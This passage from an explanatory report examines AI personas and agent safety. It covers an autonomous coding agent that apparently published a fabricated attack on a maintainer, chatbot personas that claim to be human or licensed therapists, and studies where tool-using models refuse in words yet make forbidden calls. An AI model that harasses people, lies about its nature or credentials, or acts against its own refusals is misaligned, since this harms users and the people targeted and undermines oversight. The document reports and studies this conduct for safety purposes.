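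The agent's operator left it running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously. According to the operator's account, quoted in The Shamblog, the agent was a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The agent had standing instructions to look for bugs, submit fixes, answer comments and blog about its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says their only response to the complaints was to tell the agent to act more professionally.

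### The persona file

The operator also published the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. It begins by describing the model as important and as a god of scientific programming. A list of "core truths" then instructs the agent to answer directly, without pleasantries, and to have strong opinions and stop hedging. The agent should not stand down when it is right, or let humans or other AIs bully or intimidate it, and it should push back when necessary. It should try to work things out by reading and searching before it asks for help.

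The remaining core truths are mostly about style. Answers should be short, ideally one sentence. The agent should point out when someone is about to do something stupid, with charm and without cruelty or sugar-coating. It may swear when it fits, and it should be funny without forcing jokes. It should always support free speech and the US First Amendment.

"The only real rule" comes next. It forbids being an asshole or leaking private information and allows everything else. The agent should also be the kind of coding assistant that people would want on their own projects. The last part explains that the agent starts each session without memories and that its files, which it can update, serve as its memory. If it changes this file, it should tell the user.

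All of this is ordinary English, and none of it is meant to defeat a safeguard. Shambaugh contrasts it with jailbreaks, which use elaborate role-play or strange strings of characters to get past a model's refusals. The operator didn't need a jailbreak, because nobody had asked for anything a model would normally refuse. The file even contained a rule against this sort of behaviour, but a model could take the lines about pushing back, calling things out and free speech as reasons to publish. The file didn't specify which instruction took priority.

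If the persona selection model is right, a few such lines might be enough to call up a familiar character, the brilliant programmer who gets into public fights. That is only a guess about this agent. Its operator had used several models, so a fair test would give each of them the same rejection many times, with and without the file. The setting may also have contributed, as Wang's results would suggest, because the models' training text presumably contains many angry posts about rejected code.

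### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

His case for autonomy starts with the agent's 59 hours of activity and its speed. It researched and wrote back-to-back posts of around 1,000 words, including invented facts, faster than a person could have by hand. The posts have many of the usual marks of AI writing, whereas the operator's statement rambles, has spelling mistakes and uses a different type of apostrophe. The agent already had a blog and the tools to publish on it. It also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll.

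Most of this evidence shows that software wrote the text. That is strong evidence against a human posing as the agent, but much weaker evidence against the operator having typed a one-sentence instruction and left the agent to do the rest. No outsider has logs of the operator's messages. The agent published a copy of its persona file that matches most of the operator's copy, but the operator could upload to the agent's blog, so the match does not independently confirm the operator's copy.

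In support of the 20% figure, Shambaugh points out that the operator is anonymous, can't be checked, apologised half-heartedly and waited six days. The operator could have sent messages at any time during the 59 hours, and might have wanted attention or amusement. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun an hour or two after the story became popular on the forum Hacker News. That would give the operator a financial motive if they were involved, but Shambaugh suspects opportunistic outsiders created it.

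A human impostor was a serious possibility before the operator appeared, and 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* noted that the public information couldn't rule it out. No attack of this type had happened before. Shambaugh cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Given the volume and regularity of Rathbun's output, Shambaugh's 5% seems about right. The 20% could reasonably be higher, because it depends so much on one anonymous person's word.

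Within the 75%, Shambaugh allows that the operator may have written the combative file more or less as it stands. The agent may instead have edited it into that state, since OpenClaw's default file invites changes and many of the lines read like AI text. The operator claims not to know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added, and says the agent spent time on Moltbook early on. The free-speech line complicates both accounts, because "ammendment" looks like a human misspelling. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator supplied several lines and the agent added others.

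The AI-sounding lines may have a simpler source, the ready-made rewriting instruction in OpenClaw's personality guide. An operator who pasted it in would have got much of this tone from one requested rewrite, without any gradual drift. Only the file's edit history could show which happened. Shambaugh asked for that history before the operator came forward, but the operator published only the finished file.

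### What providers let a persona change

Providers publish rules on how far a builder may alter a model's character. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. That document separates fixed rules from defaults that developers and users can change. A persona prompt comes from the builder, so it can change a default, such as whether Robin is warm or brusque, but it should not affect a fixed rule, such as one against giving customers instructions for making a weapon.

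OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Firm boundaries remain, but OpenAI retired much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. The model will presumably now make more of the decisions about how to play a persona.

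Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. An operator may give Claude a different name and personality, but may not use the persona to make it abandon its principles. Anthropic compares the model to a good actor, whose own values stay the same from role to role. Shen and colleagues measured the opposite in small open models, whose harmfulness changed greatly when the persona changed.

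These documents state what the companies intend, and a model follows them only as well as its training allows. They also work best where a boundary is easy to draw. A rule that would have stopped the Rathbun post is hard to write, because people have good reasons to criticise someone by name, and a model that always refused couldn't help a customer with a genuine complaint. The problems with this post were that it invented motives and that nobody read it before it was published. If the operator had required approval before publication, the post would have remained a draft whatever the persona file contained. Shambaugh also points out that a provider's rules have little force over someone running an open-weight model at home.

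### Training for the same refusals under any persona

A more technical reply is to train the model so that a persona has no influence on safety. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, start from a simple condition. For any harmful request $q$ and any persona $p$, the probability of a safe reply should be about the same with the persona as without it:

$$\pi(y_{\text{safe}} \mid p, q) \approx \pi(y_{\text{safe}} \mid q)$$

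Most models refuse a harmful request reliably when there is no persona, so Li and colleagues use the model's own behaviour without one as the teacher. During training they compare the probabilities it gives to possible replies in the two conditions, and penalise the difference:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid p, q)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output distributions with and without a persona is zero when the persona makes no difference. Training holds the distribution without a persona fixed, so that the model with a persona moves towards the model without one and never the reverse. The method also uses two ordinary kinds of training. One uses pairs of safe and unsafe replies, and the other uses harmless requests, which should stop the model from refusing everything.

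The method was tested on two small open models, using personas that had not appeared in training and that an automated search had selected for weakening refusals. Averaged over seven sets of harmful requests, the harmful compliance rate fell from 60.1% to 5.4% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 30.2% to 5.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. Without the new penalty, the other two kinds of training lowered the rates to 9.9% and 7.2%, so the penalty accounts for only a small part of the drop.

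The models could still play characters. On a role-playing benchmark, character consistency hardly changed in Qwen (2.83 before, 2.82 after) and dropped slightly in Llama (2.69 to 2.63). General ability fell from 65.0% to 62.9% in Qwen and stayed level in Llama. The main drawback was more refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 5.4% to 9.1% in Qwen and from 12.8% to 17.9% in Llama. Li and colleagues call this a good balance, and for Qwen it compares well with fine-tuning on example answers, which raised such refusals to 19.7%. For Llama, however, their method produced more of these refusals than either standard method they compared it with.

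Unlike PRISM, which switches persona behaviour on only for suitable requests, this method leaves the persona on and tries to protect the model's refusals. Protecting refusals makes sense when a request is obviously harmful, but it helps less with the teacher's debating partner or MJ Rathbun, where a model without a persona would have had nothing to refuse. Li and colleagues' penalty could in principle apply to those cases too, but it would then pull every reply towards the default character, and the operator would lose the persona along with the aggression.

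## Personas that pose as professionals, companions or real people

Robin's claim to be human seldom changes what a customer does. The same claim is more dangerous from a chatbot that gives medical advice. Most patients can't check a doctor's advice, so they rely on the doctor's licence, which means an outside body has examined the doctor and can stop them practising. A persona prompt can make a chatbot say "I am a licensed psychiatrist" when no such body has examined it or can stop it, and the user may then judge the advice by that claim.

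A persona can just as easily pose as a friend or a particular real person. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* explains that people readily attribute friendliness or even love to a chatbot with human-like traits, and may then trust it more and tell it more about themselves.

Making such a persona takes little skill. In November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Birger Moëll built a chatbot on Character.AI, a website for talking to invented characters. *Artificial Humans* (Moëll, 2025) describes all he had to write: a name, some keywords, a starting prompt and a long description of a compassionate "licensed clinical psychologist".

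### What models say about their own expertise

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested sixteen open-weight models with four personas: a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner and a classical musician. Each model answered four questions about its expertise, such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?", in 50 separate conversations per persona. The models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers when they had no professional persona, but in an average of 36.2% when they had one. Some answers described medical school, a residency and thousands of operations.

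The rate was 60.1% for the financial advisor and 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. The profession may not explain the difference, because the neurosurgeon's prompt mentioned 25 years of experience at top medical centres, while the advisor's mentioned only helping hundreds of clients. Diep also never asked the model directly whether it was an AI, so it could leave out that it was one without denying it.

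Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute asked six models questions such as "Are you a human?" (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026, *Disclosure By Design*). Most models admitted to being AI almost every time under a plain assistant prompt, but less than half the time when the prompt gave them a simple human character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane. When the prompt forbade them to say they were AI, all six admitted it in under 1.5% of text answers. The researchers counted evasive replies as failures, along with lies. The models, which include GPT-4o, are now old, so current rates could be quite different.

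A builder can make a persona more likely to acknowledge being an AI by adding one sentence to its prompt. When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt, the acknowledgment rate rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was roleplaying lowered it to 12.4%. The effect of the specific sentence varied by model, from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 89.5, so Robin's owner would have to test it on the model in use.

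### Tests of chatbot therapists

Therapist characters are easy to find on Character.AI, although the company's policies prohibit characters that give medical advice. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested four popular "therapists" and one "psychiatrist" for two US consumer groups. A researcher posed as an adult unhappy with an antidepressant and held one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character. One character falsely claimed to be licensed, and all five said the conversation was confidential.

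Two of the five eventually gave the user a plan for coming off the drug. Both were careful at first. When stopping first came up, one asked about side effects and whether the user had spoken to a doctor. Fifteen messages later it praised the user's bravery, and later still it suggested forgetting professional advice for a moment. Hengesbach and Winters didn't run the same conversation with an ordinary assistant, so the persona may have contributed less than the length of the chat and the user's steady pressure.

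In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots of several types to approve two bad ideas from each teenager. The bots approved about a third of the 60 requests (the total is 19 in the paper's text but 20 in its tables). Nine bots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without speaking to another human, but none supported trying cocaine.

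The three bots that told Clark they were licensed therapists approved one, three and five of the six ideas. ChatGPT and Gemini, which Clark had simply asked to act as therapists, approved one each and said they were AI. Clark ran one conversation per scenario and was the only judge, so the results are not enough to show that bots that lie about a licence also give worse advice. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) found similarly mixed results. Character.AI's "Therapist" gave the facts requested in a question that hinted at suicide. The "Therapist" in OpenAI's GPT Store handled that question properly but failed to correct a user who believed they were dead.

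The largest test, reported in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to play 15 patients with alcohol problems. Each patient had up to four weekly sessions with each chatbot. Between sessions, the software simulated the patient's week and counted bad outcomes, such as a relapse, that the patient blamed on the therapy.

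| Condition | Adverse outcomes |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, almost no instructions | 217 |
| Gemini, detailed therapist prompt | 262 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 |
| ChatGPT, detailed therapist prompt | 362 |
| US government booklet on drinking | 489 |

The two ChatGPT rows are the most useful comparison because only the prompt differed. They suggest that even a carefully written therapist persona can make a model a worse therapist. But the booklet on drinking had by far the worst results, and it is unlikely to harm people more than every chatbot does. So the simulated patients may get worse for reasons unrelated to what they read or hear. Nine people with clinical training or experience rated the patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5, which is decent but too low to treat these counts as predictions. No real patient took part in any of these tests, so they show that chatbots can give unsafe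 replies but not how many people would follow them.

### Complaints and the Pennsylvania lawsuit

404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* (April 2025) describes weeks of conversations with therapist characters in Meta's AI Studio, a tool that lets users make their own chatbots. When asked for credentials, most of the characters invented degrees and licence numbers. Meta then added a scripted reply that they were not licensed. According to 404 Media, unrelated characters also gave this reply whenever someone typed "licensed therapist". This kind of fix corrects one false claim but doesn't change the advice the characters give.

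The American Psychological Association had already asked the US Federal Trade Commission to act on chatbots that pose as psychologists, Futurism reported. In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America complained about Character.AI and Meta to the commission and to the attorneys general and licensing boards of every state. The federation had built a test character and instructed it not to say that it was licensed. The character still claimed to hold a North Carolina licence, according to a passage of the complaint reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior', Digital Rights Organizations Say*. Even a careful builder may therefore be unable to prevent such claims by instructing the character not to make them.

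Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026. A state investigator had searched the site for "psychiatry" and found Emilie, a character described as a "Doctor of psychiatry", which had about 45,500 user interactions by mid-April, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The investigator mentioned feeling sad and empty. According to the lawsuit, as reported by Michigan Public (2026), Emilie brought up depression, offered an assessment, and claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and a Pennsylvania licence, giving a false licence number. The company says its characters are fictional and carry warnings to that effect, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is Character AI?*.

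Pennsylvania's lawsuit, described in *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, relies on a law against posing as a licensed medical professional and asks the court to stop the practice. The state doesn't allege that the persona Emilie injured a patient, and under this law it doesn't have to prove what a conversation did to someone's health, which has been the hardest question in the lawsuits brought by families.

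### The course of Character.AI

Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. The company supplied the model and the website, and users wrote characters for each other, including celebrities, friends and therapists. In August 2024 the founders returned to Google in a deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, that also gave Google a licence to the technology.

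Hengesbach and Winters summarise the lawsuits over two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations on the site, Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, and Juliana Peralta, aged 13. Their families alleged that characters engaged in sexually explicit and abusive exchanges with them, that both withdrew from people around them, and that the characters offered no help when they mentioned suicidal thoughts. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle five such lawsuits. A settlement ends a case without a finding on what caused a death, so the allegation that the chatbots contributed to these deaths is serious but remains unproven. Chat records can show what a character wrote to a child, but it is much harder to establish what would have happened without the character.

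RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.ai has since stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with characters. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that a new company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app and the business in early December. Its bid was $24.7 million in cash, or about $32 million including other considerations. Disney is to pay $20 million for a technology licence. A Delaware court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

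A coalition of states objects to Character.AI's bankruptcy sale because the buyer would also get users' chats. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that the site has more than 21 million US accounts and that, according to the states, some users wrote about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The states say the contract doesn't oblige the buyer to keep the present privacy policy or honour deletion requests. Character.AI replies that the buyer will run the same service and will receive no accounts or data of users under 18. Nobody has yet shown that the sale harmed a user, but the therapist characters' promises of confidentiality were unreliable, because the company held the conversations all along and could put them up for sale.

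### Companions and loneliness

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey of US users of AI companions, found that many reported comfort, confidence or good advice, while more than a third said their bot agreed with them too much. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), which covered chatbots of any kind, found that 10% of Americans said chatbots had eased their loneliness, 5% said chatbots had made it worse, 45% noticed no change and 40% had never used one. Both surveys rely on users' own impressions, which could overstate or understate the effects.

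There is also clinical evidence of benefit from a trial, cited by Hengesbach and Winters, in which people who used a specially designed therapy bot reported less anxiety and depression. The bot's makers trained it on material based on current best practice, so the result is a good reason to build such tools but provides little evidence about characters that strangers write quickly.

The largest survey of young people, published in November 2026 by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, draws on 15,925 interviews with people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend and 68% had asked it for advice. According to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, the companion users had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness, after adjustment for other factors. The increase in probability is smaller: if 30% of other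 young people were very lonely, about 42% of companion users would be.

The survey can't show that companions cause loneliness, because Gallup interviewed each person once. Loneliness may lead teenagers to use a chatbot, or something else, such as a move to a new town, may lead to both. Statistical adjustment removes only the influence of things the survey measured. Young people with friends they knew only online also reported more loneliness, which fits the idea that lonely young people look for company wherever they can find it. The percentages are also somewhat uncertain, since 14 of the 16 national samples were not random, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or, better, assign companions at random.

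The risk is clearer when a user is in crisis. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reviews an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps, and over half the replies were unhelpful or risky. Another review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, finds that newer chatbots respond much better than earlier ones when a young person states a suicidal intention outright, but that they can still miss indirect signs.

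### Imitations of real people

Moëll's psychologist had its maker's own name, so no one else's consent was needed. Other builders have used the names of people who never agreed. In October 2024, Drew Crecente discovered a Character.AI chatbot with the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer Ann, who was murdered in 2006. The company removed it after the family complained.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's platforms carried dozens of flirtatious chatbots of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities, made without the celebrities' permission. Users created many of them, but a Meta employee made at least three. In Reuters' tests the chatbots often insisted that they were the real celebrities. Meta deleted about a dozen shortly before the story appeared.

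In both cases the companies acted only after someone else found the chatbots. A large company can protect its characters more effectively than a private person can prevent impersonation. Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over Disney's fictional characters in September 2025, according to TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (2026). A private person has no legal department searching the site and may never learn that the imitation exists.

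The unauthorised use of names and faces is well documented, as is the Crecente family's distress. Wider damage is mostly inferred. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that users may attribute a chatbot's statements to the person it imitates, which could affect that person's reputation much as a deepfake would. This is plausible, especially for someone little known, whose real views a user could not easily look up. The families' lawsuits against Character.AI don't provide evidence on this point, because they concern what characters wrote to users.

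### Does "this is an AI" help?

Character.AI has long displayed a notice under each chat saying that the character is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. Gausen and colleagues point out how small the site's "This is A.I." label is. If Emilie gives a user a licence number during the conversation, that contradicts the notice, and the user has to decide which to believe.

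Experiments on disclosure give mixed results. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues ran a trial with more than 6,200 customers in which a chatbot made sales calls for a financial company. Telling customers at the start that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80%. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Most participants who were told that an AI wrote the arguments believed it, but the arguments changed their views about as much as they did without the label. Diep cites a third study, by Metzger and colleagues (2024), in which an authoritative conversational style raised users' trust and warning them beforehand about possible inaccuracies did not lower it.

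These results may differ because a label matters most when it corrects a mistake about who is speaking. The customers on the phone probably thought they were talking to a person. Someone who opens a companion app usually knows it is software, so the label adds nothing. This is only a guess, since the experiments differ in many other ways and none of them used a therapist persona or a companion.

Reminders might even do harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo titled a 2026 article *Reminders that chatbots are not human can be risky*. A person who talks to a chatbot because nobody else is available could plausibly feel worse each time it says it isn't human. Some laws now require such reminders anyway.

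Gausen and colleagues propose a compromise in which a model may stay in character but must answer truthfully whenever someone asks whether it is an AI. A companion could still answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which they treat as a question about a role. As they acknowledge, the rule can't protect a user who never thinks to ask. It also wouldn't stop a chatbot from claiming a licence while admitting that it is an AI. In Clark's test, the companion app Nomi described itself as a licensed therapist and not human. It approved five of the six harmful ideas, more than any other bot.

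## Whether a model's refusals survive added tools, data and training

The owner of the kitchenware shop has never checked whether Robin refuses harmful requests, and probably assumes the provider took care of it. Providers and outside researchers test models for this, but most published tests send the model a harmful request in a plain chat and check whether it declines. Robin also has a persona, a refund policy, two tools and a loop. A persona alone can weaken a model's refusals, as the experiments by Shen's and Li's teams showed, and the other additions might do the same.

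The cleanest way to find out is to take one model and one set of harmful requests, and to run the requests with and without the addition. The effect of the addition is the difference between two harmful compliance rates:

$$\Delta = \text{rate}_{\text{with addition}} - \text{rate}_{\text{model alone}}$$

If an agent complies with 20 requests out of 100 and the model alone complies with 2, the addition has raised compliance by 18 percentage points. If the model alone already complied with 20, the addition made no difference, and the builder should examine the model instead. Few experiments keep everything else the same, however. A researcher who gives a model tools has to tell it about them, and many researchers also reword the requests so that the model has a use for the tools.

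### Refusing in words and acting anyway

At each step of the loop, a model can output text, a request to use a tool, or both. A refusal in the text doesn't stop the harness from carrying out a tool request. Robin could therefore tell a customer that an undamaged pan doesn't qualify for a refund and still pay the refund in the same run.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for this mismatch in six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave each model mock tools for work in six fields, such as finance, law and education, and asked for things that the field's rules forbid. Most of these requests used known tricks for getting past refusals. In 17,420 runs, some of them harmless controls, all six models sometimes made a forbidden call and then finished with a refusal. This still happened 219 times when the system prompt told the model to check that each action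 was authorised and to explain why if it could not comply.

The system prompt made a large difference. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with a neutral prompt, 73% with the safety instructions, and only 16% when the prompt encouraged it to use its tools freely. With the encouraging prompt, it refused in words in 266 runs, but had made a forbidden call in 211 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better, at 80%, 95% and 74% with the same three prompts, but mainly because it seldom used the tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

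These figures probably overstate the harm. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, so a model failed even if it opened a record, saw that it was confidential and declined to share it. When the tool only looks up data, declining to share it is at least a partial refusal, whereas declining after a refund would be too late because the money has already left the account. Cartagena and Teixeira gave the models tools in every run, so their results can't show whether the same models would have behaved better without them.

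In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison between how a model responds in chat and what it does with tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts for finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmless. The prompts came in matched sets of three, with a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and extra pressure. They used twenty fixed rules to classify tool calls as unsafe, for instance because a call requested protected health data or left out a required approval. They tested five open models and counted how many of the harmful requests each model refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools.

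| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe call | The same, neutral system prompt | The same, safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat and would have looked equally safe in a chat test, but once they had tools, Qwen's refusals failed more than twice as often as Llama's. Safety reminders helped every model, but they barely narrowed the gap between chat and tool use in Mistral and nearly closed it in Gemma. The extra pressure noticeably raised the failure rate only in Qwen (to 66%) and Mistral (to 35%).

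The 10% to 52% range counts only refusals that failed, so it differs from the difference in compliance defined above. It leaves out cases in which a model answers a harmful request in chat but makes no unsafe call when it has tools. Such cases may be common. Command R failed to refuse 33% of harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls on only 11%, and Mistral and Gemma show the same pattern. The comparison is rough, because a reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, and a run without an unsafe call may still contain harmful text. But it means the study is good evidence that refusals don't reliably carry over to tool use, and much weaker evidence that tools made these five models more harmful overall.

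Another problem is that the tool versions of the prompts named particular tools, while the chat versions never mentioned any. The model therefore received a somewhat different request as well as new abilities, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the failures to the tools alone.

To look for a cause inside the models, they also compared each model's activations on harmful and harmless chat requests. This gives a direction much like the Assistant Axis, and they used a model's position along it as a refusal signal. Adding tools weakened the signal in four of the five models and left it unchanged in Llama. In all five, when a run with an unsafe call was compared with a run without one, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time.

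However, the signal explains only part of the failure. Restoring it to its chat level eliminated 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models stopped calling tools. The remaining calls were as unsafe as before, or nearly so. Strengthening the signal enough to stop nearly all unsafe calls also stopped most of the useful ones or produced gibberish. A builder could perhaps use the signal to flag risky calls for review.

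### A cleaner test with images

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, came closer to changing only the models' access to tools. They sent the same harmful requests, each with a picture, to eleven models that can read images. The models either answered directly or could first zoom in, label objects, extract text or run code on the picture any number of times.

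All eleven models refused less often with the tools, and their rate of failing to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo, the largest increase. These increases are much smaller than the 52% for Qwen3 14B, but they come from stronger models and a better study design.

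To check whether prompt wording mattered, the team tested the five commercial models with and without tools, using both a bare prompt and a more structured one. The tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with the bare prompt and by 4.2 with the structured one, while changing the prompt alone moved it by at most 0.5. The team also tried a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture. Models failed about as often with the fake tool (34.2%) as with the real one (34.0%), so new visual information is unlikely to be the cause of the increase.

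Takehi and colleagues suspect that accumulating tool results draw the model's attention away from the original request. They found that refusal failures became more frequent as the number of tool calls rose. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model may refuse a harmful request at once without calling any tools, while a model that complies will call several. Their next experiment is more convincing. When the software showed the model the original request and picture again just before the final answer, refusal failures fell in every model, by 7.6% on average. A harness could do this on every run with little overhead, although it would not remove the whole effect.

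The largest increase came from a commercial product whose tools the team could not control. Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 33.1% of the requests in its ordinary mode and 48.2% in Google's Agentic Vision mode. Google may have changed more than the tools between the two modes, but anyone who builds on Agentic Vision gets all of those changes.

### Adding a whole harness

Builders usually put a model in a harness that has its own instructions, memory and sequence of steps as well as tools, so it makes sense to test the harness as a whole. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested five research harnesses for chemistry, biology and drug discovery. They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, each alone and inside each harness. The table shows the share of direct requests, made without any trick, that produced a harmful answer in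 at least one of three tries.

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

With 50 requests, a 2% difference is a single request, so most of the small differences are not meaningful. The DrugAgent results are too large to be chance. GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to one of the 50 requests on its own and to 36 inside DrugAgent. Counting the most harmful of three answers to each request overstates the risk in a typical conversation, but GPT-5.2 also refused much less often inside agents when single tries were averaged. It complied with 1.3% of requests on its own, 50% in DrugAgent, 16% in Biomni and 15% in ChemToolAgent.

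The results don't suggest that this is a side effect of greater scientific ability. On 50 difficult science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% alone, 76% in STELLA and 28% in DrugAgent. STELLA therefore improved the model's science without weakening its refusals of direct requests, while DrugAgent made both worse. DrugAgent's low score also raises a doubt about the 72%, because some of its harmful answers may well have been useless. GPT-5.5 judged which answers were harmful, using three prompts, and no chemist checked whether the chemistry was right.

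GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four, showed no increase in any harness. But under an adaptive attack, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's earlier answers, its harmful compliance rate rose from 2% alone to between 8% and 30% in the five harnesses. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%, and GPT-5.6-Luna's from 10% to between 28% and 66%. GPT-5.2's rate was already 56% without a harness, and it rose in some harnesses and fell in others. In STELLA, which had looked harmless under direct requests, the rate reached 54% for GPT-5.5 and 30% for GPT-6-Luna. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once for each combination because of its cost, so the exact figures could easily change.

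Nobody knows which part of a harness weakens a model's refusals. Lee and colleagues switched off components under adaptive pressure. Without its tools, Biomni's rate went from 56% to 60% with GPT-5.5 and from 28% to 22% with GPT-6-Luna. Removing STELLA's memory or external tools changed its rates by at most 4 points. Since the rates stayed far above the 2% for the model alone, the tools and memory are probably not the main cause in these two harnesses. That leaves the instructions, the repeated calls to the model and the way the software passes text between them. These parts are hard to separate because removing one often breaks the agent or forces a change in another.

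Refusals may also explain less of GPT-6-Luna's low rate of harmful answers to direct requests than they seem to. The judges marked fewer than 3% of its answers as harmful both without a harness and inside DrugAgent, but a keyword search found explicit refusals in only 46% of answers without a harness and 9% inside DrugAgent. The other answers could be safe alternatives, incomplete attempts or mistakes. If many of them are failed attempts, a more capable model in the same harness might give more harmful answers.

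### Retrieved documents

Retrieval can make a model's answers less safe, even though it often makes them more accurate. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found this in five small models, GPT-4o-mini and four open ones with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On one set of harmful requests, Mistral 7B refused 86% by itself, 57% when it could search Wikipedia, and 47% or 57% when it could search the web, depending on the agent software. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 75% to 68% with Wikipedia and to 57% or 63% with the web. Telling the agents to consider ethics before searching and to check their answers afterwards recovered some of the loss in most cases, and occasionally all of it.

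In a follow-up with a small Llama model, a single retrieved document caused most of the decline in safety, and better search results made little difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text changes a model's behaviour. But their agents, unlike the plain models, also had instructions to search and to answer from the results. Those instructions may have pushed the models towards completing the task, which is one explanation Yu and colleagues offer.

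*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) separates the effect of the documents from that of the search by giving the agent a fixed web page chosen in advance. Across eight open models, the share of replies with substantial harm rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with one, and the average score on the paper's five-point harm scale rose from 1.80 to 2.66. With a page on an unrelated subject, the average was 1.72, which is evidence against the idea that any retrieved text makes replies more harmful.

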